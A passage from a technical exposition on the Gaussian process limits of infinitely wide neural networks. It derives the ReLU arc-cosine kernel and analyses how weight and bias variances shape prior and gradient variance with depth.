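Researchers have also derived Gaussian process limits for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, and for recurrent networks, which reuse one weight matrix at every time step, as well as for graph networks, attention layers and autoencoders with tied weights. Yang (2019) covered most of these at once with "tensor programs", which describe a network as a list of lines, each of which either multiplies a vector by a weight matrix or applies a function to every coordinate. Reused weights are the main complication, because a layer that shares its matrix with an earlier one is not independent of it, so a proof cannot treat each layer's weights as drawn independently. Agazzi and colleagues handle this by conditioning on everything computed so far. They prove their convergence rate for any program whose functions are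 Lipschitz, and extend the language to cover attention-type layers. Yang's theorem allows a broader class of functions but gives no rate.

### When the limit fails

The central limit theorem needs many terms, finite variances and enough independence, and a network that lacks any of these can have a different limit. Some researchers want a different limit because a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel cannot learn hidden-layer features from data. MacKay and Neal both noted this loss for networks with one hidden layer, and Matthews and colleagues consider it more pressing now that the limit extends to deep networks.

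Heavy-tailed weights break the finite-variance condition. In a sum of many terms with finite variance, even the largest term is a negligible share of the total. If the variance is infinite, the largest few terms can be as big as all the others combined, so individual hidden units still noticeably affect the output at any width. With suitable scaling, a network with one hidden layer then converges to a process based on a non-Gaussian stable distribution. A sum of independent draws from a stable distribution has a distribution of the same shape. Neal studied such priors and thought that a combination of Gaussian and non-Gaussian priors looked most interesting for networks with several hidden layers.

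Dependent weights also change the limit. Apollonio and colleagues study a prior in which all the weights leaving a hidden unit share a random variance, so a unit with a large variance affects everything above it. The usual prior is the special case in which this variance is always 1/N. In general, the wide network converges to a mixture of Gaussian processes whose kernel stays random, and its outputs remain dependent. The original proof took the layer widths to infinity in a prescribed order, and Apollonio and colleagues give conditions under which the order doesn't matter.

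Many Bayesians place a further prior on the weight variance because they don't know what value to give it, and this has a similar effect. Williams noticed that averaging over the variance makes the weights dependent, since they all share it, so the central limit theorem no longer applies. For each fixed variance the limit is still a Gaussian process, so one can still use the theory by computing the kernel for each value and averaging the predictions.

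A network can also avoid a Gaussian process limit if some of its layers stay narrow. Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020), in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, hold one or more hidden layers at a fixed width while the others grow. Each stretch of wide layers converges to a Gaussian process, and the whole network converges to a composition of these processes, with the random output of each as the input to the next. The proof requires the later stretches to converge uniformly over the inputs that the earlier ones might produce.

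The outputs of such a network stay dependent no matter how wide the other layers are. If the bottleneck is the last hidden layer, the earlier formula for a ReLU network without biases holds with the bottleneck's width B in place of N. The correlation between squared outputs is then 0.14 for 10 units and 0.29 for one. Agrawal and colleagues also found that narrowing one layer raised the probability that the model assigned to the data in three example datasets.

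## The kernel of a deep ReLU network

The recursion from the previous section gives the covariance of a wide network's outputs at two inputs, one hidden layer at a time:

```
K^l(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)]        (l = 1, …, L)
```

Here u and v are jointly normal with mean zero, and K^(l−1) gives their two variances and their covariance. Lee and colleagues stress that the kernel at a pair of inputs depends on the layer below only through these three numbers, and so never on any other input. The recursion starts from K⁰, the kernel of the first pre-activations, and ends at K^L, the kernel of the output. For most activation functions the average over u and v requires numerical integration, but for the ReLU it has a closed form.

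### Deriving the ReLU average

Let q and q' be the variances of u and v, and let θ be the angle between 0 and π whose cosine is the correlation between u and v.

1. Take out the variances. Since φ(cz) = cφ(z) for any c > 0, E[φ(u)φ(v)] = √(qq') E[φ(s)φ(t)], where s = u/√q and t = v/√q' both have variance 1.
2. Rotate to independent variables. If g and h are independent standard normal variables, then s = g and t = g cos θ + h sin θ have variance 1 and correlation cos θ, as required.
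3. Switch to polar coordinates, g = r cos α and h = r sin α. This turns s into r cos α and t into r cos(α − θ).
4. Find the region that contributes. The product φ(s)φ(t) is zero unless s and t are both positive. The first is positive for α between −π/2 and π/2, the second for α between θ − π/2 and θ + π/2. They overlap in a wedge from θ − π/2 to π/2, which has an opening of π − θ.
5. Integrate over the wedge, using the density e^(−r²/2)/2π and the area element r dr dα:

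```
E[φ(s) φ(t)] = (1/2π) × ∫ r³ e^(−r²/2) dr × ∫ cos α cos(α − θ) dα

             = (1/2π) × 2 × ½ [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]
```

The radial integral runs from 0 to infinity and equals 2. The angular integrand is cos α cos(α − θ) = ½[cos θ + cos(2α − θ)]. Integrated over the wedge, the first term gives ½(π − θ) cos θ and the second gives ½ sin θ.

Putting the variances back gives the recursion for a ReLU network, in which q and q' are the variances that K^(l−1) assigns to the two inputs:

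```
K^l(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(qq') [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

cos θ = K^(l−1)(x, x') / √(qq')
```

The wedge covers a fraction (π − θ)/2π of the plane, which is the probability that a hidden unit is active for both inputs. That probability is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/4 for uncorrelated ones and 0 when the correlation is −1.

Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived this function as one of a family of "arc-cosine kernels" for activation functions that equal zⁿ for positive z and zero otherwise. The step function is n = 0 and the ReLU is n = 1. They solved the case n = 0 by contour integration and obtained the others by differentiating under the integral sign, which takes more work than the wedge argument does for the ReLU alone. Their definition includes a factor of 2, so the ReLU kernel of an input with itself is its squared length. The average above is half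 of their kernel, and a weight variance of σ_w² = 2 cancels the factor of one half.

There are other ways to derive this result. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) diagonalises the covariance matrix first, and describes the restriction to the region where both units are active as "the only nifty step of the derivation". *Guiding Neural Network Initialization via Marginal Likelihood Maximization* (Tai and Huang, 2020) carries the biases through the whole integral.

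### From one layer to many

A kernel can be written as an inner product K(x, x') = Φ(x)·Φ(x'), where Φ maps each input to a vector of features. Cho and Saul's derivation above covers one layer acting on input vectors. To extend it to deeper networks, they applied Φ repeatedly, as in Φ(Φ(x)), and obtained a correct recursion. Matthews and colleagues call this step a type error, because Φ takes vectors of d numbers and returns vectors that may be infinitely long, so it can't be applied to its own output.

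The argument can be repaired with the matrix square root of the 2 × 2 covariance matrix of u and v. The two columns of this square root have lengths √q and √q', and their inner product is the covariance of u and v. The inner products of these columns with a vector of independent standard normal variables have the same joint distribution as u and v, so the one-layer formula applies with the columns in place of x and x'. *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) writes the recursion in this form for any number of inputs. The repaired argument establishes the formula, but showing that actual wide networks follow it requires the convergence theorem of the previous section.

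Cho and Saul used their kernels in support vector machines rather than for Bayesian inference. They stacked up to six layers and found that the stacked kernels worked well only if the layers above the first used the ReLU version. They hypothesized, without proof, that this was because the ReLU kernel is the only one in the family that preserves the length of its inputs, whereas the step-function kernel discards it and the kernels for higher powers distort it.

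### One layer in numbers

If σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0, and the pre-activations at two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, then θ is 60 degrees, or π/3. Then sin θ = 0.866 and (π − θ) cos θ = 2.094 × 0.5 = 1.047, which add up to 1.913. Multiplying by σ_w²/(2π) = 1/π gives a covariance of 0.609 in the next layer. For the variances, θ = 0 and the same sum equals π, so each variance stays at (1/π) × π = 1. The correlation therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.609, and the angle shrinks from 60 to 52.5 degrees.

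| Angle before | Correlation before | Correlation after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.881 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.609 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.318 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.109 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

The new correlation is never negative because ReLU outputs are never negative. Inputs that point in opposite directions become uncorrelated, since a hidden unit without a bias is never active for both. In Williams's kernel for the error function, such inputs have a correlation near −1.

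Over much of the range the function is nearly a straight line. If c is the old correlation, the new one is approximately 1/π + c/2 + c²/(2π) for small c. Even at c = 0.5 this gives 0.608, close to the exact value of 0.609. Random vectors with many coordinates tend to be almost perpendicular, so for such inputs a single ReLU layer roughly halves the correlation and adds 1/π. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) uses this approximation, without the c² term, to simplify the kernels of ReLU networks.

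### Without biases, scale and angle separate

Set σ_b² = 0. At θ = 0 the bracket in the recursion equals π, so K^l(x, x) = (σ_w²/2) K^(l−1)(x, x) for every input. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the two variances gives the correlation in layer l:

```
c_l = (1/π) [sin θ_(l−1) + (π − θ_(l−1)) cos θ_(l−1)],      θ_(l−1) = arccos c_(l−1)
```

The weight variance has cancelled. It is also absent from the starting correlation, c_0, which is the cosine of the ordinary angle θ between the input vectors x and x'. So no correlation in any layer depends on σ_w². The kernel of the output is a product of three factors:

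```
K^L(x, x') = σ_w² (σ_w²/2)^L  ×  (‖x‖ ‖x'‖ / d)  ×  g_L(θ)
```

The function g_L starts from g_0(θ) = cos θ and applies the map above L times, so it depends only on the angle and the depth. The extra σ_w² comes from the first weight matrix, which acts on the inputs before any ReLU. For networks without random biases, *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2022) writes each step of the recursion in the same form, as the square root of the product of the two variances times a function of the correlation.

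The weight scale therefore affects the size of the sampled functions but not their shape. With three hidden layers, for example, the first factor is 2 × 1³ = 2 at σ_w² = 2 and 1 × (1/2)³ = 0.125 at σ_w² = 1. Lowering the weight variance from 2 to 1 makes the prior variance 16 times smaller and every sampled function 4 times smaller, without changing any correlations. If each layer has its own weight variance, the kernel depends on these variances only through their product.

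None of this requires infinite width. As the previous section noted, rescaling the weights of such a network only rescales its output, so two priors that differ only in weight scale generate the same functions up to a constant factor. Changing the scale therefore doesn't make the functions wigglier or smoother. The scale still matters once there are data, because it sets the size of the functions relative to the noise.

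### How biases mix scale and shape

A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra, constant input. In the first layer, K⁰ equals (σ_w²/d)(x·x' + dσ_b²/σ_w²), which is the kernel of a layer without biases whose inputs all have an extra coordinate √d σ_b/σ_w. This coordinate pulls all inputs towards a common direction. Raising σ_w² shrinks it, which changes the angles between inputs. The biases of later layers have the same effect on the hidden activations.

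For a network with one hidden layer and two perpendicular inputs with ‖x‖² = ‖x'‖² = d, the table gives the output's prior variance and the correlation between the outputs at the two inputs.

| σ_w² | Variance, σ_b² = 0 | Correlation, σ_b² = 0 | Variance, σ_b² = 0.2 | Correlation, σ_b² = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0.318 | 2.4 | 0.418 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.318 | 0.375 | 0.755 |

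Without biases, a fourfold cut in σ_w² does not change the correlation, but with a bias variance of 0.2 it raises the correlation from 0.418 to 0.755, so the sampled functions become much flatter as well as smaller. Biases also make the correlation depend on the lengths of the inputs. Without biases, x and 2x always have correlation 1, but with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.2, the first-layer pre-activations of an input with ‖x‖² = d and its double have a correlation of 0.989. Multiplying σ_w² and σ_b² by the same number preserves the angles in the first layer but not in later layers, because the new bias variance is added to a signal that has changed by a different factor.

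### What the sampled functions look like

Without biases, f(cx) = c f(x) for every c > 0, so a sampled function is a straight line along each ray from the origin, and its standard deviation is proportional to ‖x‖. If the input is a single number, there are only two rays, so every sample consists of two half-lines that meet at the origin, however deep and wide the network is. The two slopes, measured outwards from the origin, are independent with one hidden layer and have correlation 0.318 with two hidden layers.

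With a single hidden layer and no biases, every sampled function is also restricted to the sum of a linear function and an even function, because the ReLU is the sum of z/2 and |z|/2. A second hidden layer removes this restriction.

With biases, the standard deviation still grows linearly far from the origin, because the squared length of the input eventually outweighs the bias terms. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, show that this growth can be too slow for classification. Far from the data, the mean output and standard deviation of a finite Bayesian ReLU network both grow linearly, so their ratio approaches a constant and the network may remain confident in a class. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig attribute the problem to the finite number of hidden units, whereas the variance of a Gaussian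 process built from infinitely many ReLUs grows with the cube of the distance.

Infinite width alone does not produce cubic growth, however, because the variance of the kernel derived here is quadratic too. The difference comes from where the ReLUs bend. Kristiadi and colleagues space the bends evenly along the whole line, so more of them lie between the origin and an input further out. With one input and Gaussian weights and biases, a hidden unit bends at −b/w, and half of the units bend within σ_b/σ_w of the origin. For σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.2 that distance is 0.32, and few units bend far away.

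The roughness of the samples depends on the kernel at small angles. For one hidden layer without biases,

```
g_1(θ) ≈ 1 − θ²/2 + θ³/3π
```

The mean squared difference between two outputs of variance 1 is 2 − 2g_1(θ), which is about θ² for small θ, so the typical difference is proportional to the angle, as for a function with a well-defined slope. Cho and Saul (2011) express this geometrically in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*: their ReLU kernel preserves the distance between neighbouring inputs exactly, although it is highly nonlinear. It shrinks larger distances. For example, two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees are 1 apart, but their feature vectors are 0.88 apart. With a step function instead of a ReLU, the correlation is 1 − θ/π, so the typical difference is proportional to √θ, as in a random walk.

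Functions sampled from a ReLU network have a slope everywhere, but the slope itself changes like a random walk. A correlation function that is smooth at zero angle has no odd powers of θ in its expansion there, whereas the ReLU correlation function has a θ³ term. Because of this term, the correlation between the slopes at two nearby points on a circle falls off linearly with the angle, as 1 − 2θ/π. In a deeper network the term becomes Lθ³/(3π), so its coefficient grows with depth but the power of θ stays the same.

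Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, find that for networks that have biases and take inputs on a circle or an ordinary sphere, the samples have smoothness 3/2, meaning they have fractional derivatives of every order below 3/2 and of none above. They explain the fractional part of 3/2 by comparing the network's slope to a random walk. A finite ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. As the width grows, the jumps become smaller and more frequent, much as a random walk with ever smaller steps turns into Brownian motion, which is continuous but nowhere differentiable. The convergence theorem of Matthews and colleagues left open whether the limit is continuous. *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (2021) proved that the limit exists as a continuous Gaussian process.

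Smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU produce kernels without the kink, and if the network has biases, samples from the Gaussian process have derivatives of every order. Leaky ReLU, whose slope for negative inputs is small instead of zero, is in the same class as ReLU because the class depends on how the activation function behaves at zero. *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (Takhanov, 2026) compares kernels by how well a combination of n fixed functions can approximate them, which is easier for smoother kernels. On the ordinary sphere, the error for the ReLU kernel falls no faster than n^(−3/4). For the much rougher Laplace kernel, e^(−γ‖x−x'‖), it falls as n^(−1/4), and for a Gaussian kernel that is not too narrow, it falls exponentially.

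Holzmüller and Schölpple show that, on a sphere, the ReLU kernel has the same reproducing kernel Hilbert space (the set of functions that can be built from the kernel) at every depth, starting from one hidden layer with biases or two without. Earlier work on a related kernel, which describes training, had concluded that infinitely wide networks cannot explain the benefits of depth in practice. Holzmüller and Schölpple's result supports extending that conclusion to the kernel here. Depth could still matter when data are limited, because two kernels can share a set of functions but weight those functions very differently.

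### Computing the kernel matrix

For n inputs, prediction requires the n × n matrix of K^L at all pairs. With the ReLU the procedure is:

1. Compute K⁰ for all pairs from the inner products of the inputs.
2. Read the n variances off the diagonal, and divide each entry by the square root of the product of its two variances to get the correlations.
3. Limit the correlations to the range from −1 to 1, since rounding can push them slightly outside it, and take the arccosine.
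4. Apply the closed form to every entry to get the next layer's matrix.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been L layers.

The inner products take about n²d operations and the layers about n²L, so the total is proportional to n²(d + L) and doesn't depend on the width. For 10,000 inputs and ten hidden layers, step 4 evaluates the formula a billion times, or half that using the symmetry of the matrix. The matrix takes up 800 megabytes in double precision. Without biases, one can evaluate g_L from the angles once and rescale the result for any σ_w². Lee and colleagues report that computing the kernel usually takes less time than solving the linear system needed for prediction, which takes a number of operations proportional to n³.

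Activation functions whose integral has no closed form require numerical integration in place of step 4. Computing the integral separately for each pair of inputs and each layer, on a grid of n_g × n_g values of (u, v), takes time proportional to n_g² L n². Lee and colleagues avoid this by computing the integrals in advance. They rescale all inputs to the same length, so that in every layer all inputs have the same variance and the integral depends only on that variance and the correlation. They then tabulate the integral for n_v variances and n_c correlations, and for each pair and layer they interpolate between the four nearest entries. A correlation of exactly 1 needs a separate one-dimensional table because the covariance matrix is then singular.

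This reduces the computation to n_g² n_v n_c + L n². If all the grids have 500 points, n = 10,000 and L = 10, direct integration takes 2.5 × 10^14 evaluations. Building the table takes about 6 × 10^10, only once, and the interpolation then takes little compute. The same table serves any depth, dataset, weight variance and bias variance, as long as the layer variances stay within its range. Lee and colleagues tested the method on the ReLU, and it closely matched the exact kernel at depths from 0 to 9 with σ_w² = 1.6 and σ_b² = 0.1. However, rescaling the inputs discards their lengths. If the lengths carry information and are kept, the two variances can differ and the table needs a third dimension.

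## How prior variance changes with depth

In a ReLU network without biases, the weight variance sets the scale of the functions the network generates but doesn't affect their shape. The prior variance measures that scale, and every hidden layer multiplies it by the same factor. Unless this factor is exactly 1, the prior variance grows or shrinks exponentially with depth.

To follow a single input x through the network, set x = x' in the kernel recursion and write q_l for K^l(x, x). The bracket in the ReLU formula equals π, as it did without biases, and the recursion becomes

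```
q_0 = σ_b² + σ_w² ‖x‖²/d

q_l = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) q_(l−1)        (l = 1, …, L)
```

The second line is the variance map, and q_L is the prior variance of the output. The first line has no factor of one half because no ReLU acts on the inputs.

### Why a ReLU layer halves the variance

A pre-activation u is distributed symmetrically around zero, so its positive values contribute exactly half of E[u²]. Its squared activation φ(u)² equals u² when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so if u has variance q, then E[φ(u)²] = q/2. A unit in the next layer sums N such activations, each multiplied by a weight of variance σ_w²/N, and adds a bias of variance σ_b². Its pre-activation therefore has variance σ_w² q/2 + σ_b².

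The prior variance at each layer depends on the mean square of the previous layer's ReLU outputs, not on their variance. The weights have mean zero, so the variance of a weight times an activation is the weight's variance times the activation's mean square. The mean square is 0.5q, while the variance is only 0.34q because the output is never negative and has a mean of about 0.40√q. Using 0.34 in place of 0.5 would give 2.93 as the weight variance that preserves the signal, but that value multiplies the prior variance by 1.47 at every layer, or by about 46 over ten layers.

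This argument requires only that the pre-activations have symmetric distributions, which they do at any width because the weights and biases do. The variance map is therefore exact for a network of width 5 as well as in the infinite limit. However, it describes an average over draws of the weights, and *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) criticizes analyses of this kind because the average may not describe any single network. The later discussion of finite width covers this problem.

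### Solving the recursion

Write a = σ_w²/2. The variance q_0 of the first pre-activations passes through L ReLU layers, so it arrives at the output multiplied by a^L. The bias variance that enters at layer l passes through only the L − l layers above it. Adding up these contributions gives

```
q_L = a^L q_0 + σ_b² (1 + a + a² + … + a^(L−1))

    = a^L q_0 + σ_b² (1 − a^L)/(1 − a)        if σ_w² ≠ 2

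    = q_0 + L σ_b²                            if σ_w² = 2
```

If σ_w² is below 2, the variance tends to q* = σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2) as depth grows, and each layer multiplies the distance from this limit by a = σ_w²/2. Without biases the limit is zero, so the sampled functions shrink towards the zero function. With biases the limit is positive and doesn't depend on the input, so a deep enough network has nearly the same prior variance at every input. The convergence experiment of Matthews and colleagues uses σ_w² = 0.8 and σ_b² = 0.2. With these values, an input with ‖x‖² = d has variances of 1, 0.6, 0.44 and 0.376 at successive layers, approaching the limit of 1/3. Of the 0.376 after three hidden layers, only 0.8 × 0.4³ ≈ 0.051 comes from the input, and the rest comes from the biases.

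If σ_w² is above 2, the variance grows exponentially with depth. Biases add to the variance, since each layer's bias variance also grows through the later layers, but they don't change the rate.

At the critical weight variance, σ_w² = 2, the weights in each layer double the signal's second moment and the ReLU halves it. Without biases, the variance therefore stays at q_0 = 2‖x‖²/d at every depth. With biases, it grows only linearly, by σ_b² per layer. In *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) recommend σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0 for ReLU networks because this is the only setting that keeps every input's variance constant with depth.

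A plot of q_l against q_(l−1) is a straight line with intercept σ_b² and slope σ_w²/2. The variance stays constant only where this line meets the diagonal q_l = q_(l−1). A line with slope below 1 always meets the diagonal, at q*. A line with slope 1 lies on the diagonal if there are no biases and runs parallel above it if there are. A line with slope above 1 moves farther from the diagonal as q_(l−1) grows.

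σ_w² must be set more precisely in deeper networks. Without biases, the variance stays within a factor of 10 of its starting value if σ_w² is between 0.93 and 4.31 for three hidden layers, or between 1.91 and 2.09 for 50.

### What a fixed weight prior does

Whether prior variance explodes with depth under a fixed weight prior, as is often claimed, depends on what "fixed" means. People use the word both for a weight variance that does not depend on the width and for a σ_w² that stays the same as layers are added.

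Under the standard normal prior, σ_w² equals N in the hidden layers, so each layer multiplies the variance by N/2. For a unit-length input, Noci and colleagues give the prior variance as (N/2)^L, where L is the number of hidden layers, and call it "extremely high". At width N = 100 with three hidden layers, the variance is 50³ = 125,000, a standard deviation of about 354.

That figure leaves out biases. Including them, also with variance 1, raises q_0 from 1 to 2 for a unit-length input and the output variance to 252,551. Practitioners usually standardise inputs so that each coordinate has variance 1, which gives a typical input with 10 coordinates ‖x‖² ≈ 10. At such an input, the output of the 21,401-parameter network described earlier has a prior standard deviation of about 1,170.

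Such a prior is far too wide for regression on targets that have also been scaled to variance 1. Even with the smaller standard deviation of 354, fewer than one in a hundred sampled functions would have a value between −3 and 3 at a given input. In classification, a softmax turns the network's outputs into class probabilities, so outputs that differ by hundreds put nearly all the probability on one class before the model has any data.

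Width makes matters worse under this prior. Doubling the width of every hidden layer multiplies the variance by 2^L.

| Width N | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 9.8 × 10^6 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 9.8 × 10^16 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 250,000 | 1.25 × 10^8 | 9.8 × 10^26 |

The table assumes a unit-length input and no biases. If the weight variance v is the same at every width N, each layer multiplies the prior variance by Nv/2. The prior variance therefore explodes with depth when v is greater than 2/N and vanishes when v is less than 2/N. The standard normal prior (v = 1) preserves variance only in a network of width 2.

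The other kind of fixed prior divides the weight variance by the width and keeps σ_w² the same regardless of the number of layers. The prior variance doesn't depend on width, but it can increase or decrease with depth. With σ_w² = 3, it grows by a factor of about 58 over 10 layers and 6 × 10^8 over 50. With σ_w² = 1, it falls to about a thousandth of its starting value over 10 layers. The next table starts every network from q_0 = 1, so the entries show only the effect of the hidden layers.

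| Weight prior | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ_w² = 1, no biases | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.00098 | 8.9 × 10^−16 |
| σ_w² = 1, σ_b² = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.201 | 0.2 |
| σ_w² = 2, no biases | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 | 6 |
| σ_w² = 3, no biases | 1.5 | 3.4 | 58 | 6.4 × 10^8 |
| σ_w² = 3, σ_b² = 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 69 | 7.7 × 10^8 |
| Standard normal, N = 100, no biases | 50 | 125,000 | 9.8 × 10^16 | 8.9 × 10^84 |

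A fixed weight prior can thus either shrink or inflate the prior variance. When Matthews and colleagues compared Bayesian ReLU networks with the matching Gaussian processes, they corrected the weight variances so that the prior variance would not fall as they added layers. Biases keep the variance from vanishing, as the second row shows, but almost all of the remaining variance comes from the biases.

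Scaled priors differ only modestly at small depths. With three hidden layers and σ_w² between 1 and 3, the standard deviation is between about 0.35 and 1.8 times its starting value, and rescaling the output could correct this. Under the standard normal prior, the standard deviation is already far from its starting value after one hidden layer if that layer is wide.

### From training to priors

The critical value came from research on initializing networks for training, not on priors. Gradient descent starts from random weights, and for years deep networks trained badly from the usual initializations. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, studied networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each, using activation functions such as tanh. A common heuristic drew each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where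 n is the number of units in the layer below, giving a variance of 1/(3n).

Near zero, tanh is close to the identity function, so Glorot and Bengio treated the network as linear. A linear layer multiplies the variance by n times the weight variance, and this product is 1/3 under the heuristic. Five layers would therefore reduce the variance to 1/243 of its initial value. Preserving the variance in the forward pass requires a weight variance of 1/n. Preserving the gradient variance in the backward pass requires 1 divided by the width of the layer above. Glorot and Bengio compromised on 2 divided by the sum of the two widths. If all layers are equally wide, this rule satisfies both conditions and amounts to σ_w² = 1.

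The average singular value of a layer's Jacobian indicates how much the layer stretches or shrinks small changes in its input. In tanh networks, it was around 0.8 with the new scheme and 0.5 with the old one. The new scheme also made training substantially faster.

Five years later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, redid the calculation for the ReLU. The linear approximation fails there because the ReLU doesn't approximate the identity on any interval centred on zero. With weights distributed symmetrically around zero and no biases, they obtained the factor of one half derived above, so preserving variance required a weight variance of 2/n. The exact value for the first layer would be 1/n, since no ReLU precedes it, but they used 2/n there too because a single factor of 2 doesn't grow with depth. This is why q_0 is 2‖x‖²/d, not ‖x‖²/d, at the critical value.

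Glorot and Bengio's rule halves the variance at every ReLU layer. He and colleagues compared the two rules on image classifiers of different depths:

- With 14 weight layers, the error rates were nearly the same. The correct class was missing from the model's top five guesses for 13.34% of images with the new rule and 13.44% with the old one.
- With 22 layers, both networks trained, but the error started to fall earlier with the new rule.
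- With 30 layers, the network that used the old rule stalled completely, and its gradients were vanishing.

They also explained why an earlier group had trouble with deep networks whose weights all had a standard deviation of 0.01. Like the standard normal prior, this choice fixes the weight variance regardless of width, but the variance is 10,000 times smaller. They calculated that in a network with ten convolutional layers, the standard deviation of the gradient reaching the second layer was about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule.

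The 22-layer network learned even though halving the variance 22 times reduces it by a factor of about four million, which suggests that training can tolerate badly scaled initial weights. An optimiser can move the weights away from their initial values and doesn't use those values again. A prior, however, remains a factor in the posterior and continues to affect the model's predictions far from the data. A scale that would only slow down training can therefore make a Bayesian network's uncertainty meaningless.

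A rule that preserves variance can still give the output an unsuitable variance. He and colleagues noticed that if the inputs are raw pixel values between −128 and 128, their rule carries that scale to the output, where it can make the softmax overflow. They avoided this by giving the last three layers smaller weights. Noci and colleagues applied the rule to Bayesian networks as the "He-prior" and generalised it to let users set the output variance directly, as the section on choosing a weight prior explains.

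The same calculation works for activation functions that multiply negative values by a constant slope s instead of setting them to zero. The negative side contributes s² times as much as the positive side, so each layer multiplies the variance by σ_w²(1 + s²)/2. The critical weight variance is therefore 2/(1 + s²), which is 1.88 for s = 0.25, the starting slope that He and colleagues used. At s = 1 the function is the identity, and the formula gives Glorot and Bengio's value of 1.

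### Gradients grow and shrink by the same factor

Training and some methods of sampling from a posterior rely on gradients, so it matters that depth affects them too. Let δ_j^l be the derivative of the output f(x) with respect to the pre-activation z_j^l. The chain rule gives it layer by layer, from the output down:

```
δ_j^(l−1) = φ'(z_j^(l−1)) Σ_i W_ij^l δ_i^l
```

The slope φ' is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't, and each happens half of the time. The sum has N terms whose weights have variance σ_w²/N, so its mean square is σ_w² times that of δ^l. Together these give

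```
E[(δ^(l−1))²] = (σ_w²/2) E[(δ^l)²]
```

This is the variance map without the bias term, applied backward through the layers. Here the factor of one half arises because the ReLU blocks the gradient through half of the units, whereas in the forward pass it arises because the ReLU removes half of the second moment of a signal.

He and colleagues derived this by assuming that a unit's slope is independent of the gradient from the layers above. For networks without biases, part of the result can be confirmed without that assumption. Since f(cx) = c f(x) for c > 0, the slope of f at x in the direction of x is f(x)/‖x‖. Its variance is q_L/‖x‖², or (σ_w²/d)(σ_w²/2)^L, which has the same factor (σ_w²/2)^L as the output variance.

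The gradient with respect to a weight W_ij^l is δ_i^l times the activation φ(z_j^(l−1)). δ_i^l depends on the layers above the weight, and the activation depends on the layers below it. The mean square of each contains a power of σ_w²/2, and in a network without biases the two exponents add up to L − 1 for weights between hidden layers, whichever layer the weight is in. Glorot and Bengio derived the equivalent result for linear networks and were surprised to see it in their experiments, where the gradients with respect to pre-activations shrank towards the input but the gradients with respect to weights stayed roughly constant across layers.

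Changing the weight scale affects all the hidden layers alike. With 50 hidden layers, the mean squared weight gradient at σ_w² = 3 is about 6 × 10^8 times its value at σ_w² = 2. Matthews and colleagues sampled their posteriors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the log posterior to propose moves. Extreme gradients would make it harder to find a workable step size.

### Why tanh networks behave differently

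The outputs of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so the mean square of a hidden activation is less than 1. The variance of a pre-activation above the first layer is therefore less than σ_w² + σ_b² at any depth. With σ_w² = 3 and no biases, the prior variance of a tanh network stays below 3, while that of a ReLU network with 50 hidden layers grows by a factor of hundreds of millions.

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) describes how the variance behaves below that ceiling. For tanh, the variance map is a concave curve, steep for small variances and flatter for large ones. With any nonzero bias variance, it crosses the diagonal at exactly one positive value, and the variance converges to that value from any start. Without biases, the variance falls to zero if σ_w is below 1. If σ_w is above 1, small variances grow and large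 ones shrink toward the same positive value. Convergence often took only about four layers, and simulations of single networks with 1,000 hidden units agreed well with the predicted curves.

A ReLU network has no such self-correction because its variance map is a straight line. Without biases, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies every activation by 10, whatever the input's size. Self-correction makes tanh networks lose the length of the input within a few layers, whereas a ReLU network at the critical value retains it.

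Because tanh is bounded, a tanh network of width N whose weights and biases all have variance 1 has an output variance of at most N + 1 at every depth. At width 100 this limit is 101, whereas a ReLU network with the same width and prior and three hidden layers has an output variance of more than 125,000. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* uses tanh networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers and standard normal weights to show how hard it is to control functions through a weight prior. Depth cannot make the variance explode in those examples, so they illustrate a different difficulty from that of ReLU networks.

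Tanh networks without biases are critical at σ_w² = 1, but their variance still decays with depth l. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, describe a decay proportional to 1/l, and expanding tanh for small inputs gives roughly 1/(2l). After 50 layers the variance is therefore of order 0.01, compared with 10^−15 for a ReLU network that halves it at each layer. For Swish and GELU, two smooth relatives of the ReLU, the variance approaches a positive fixed value.

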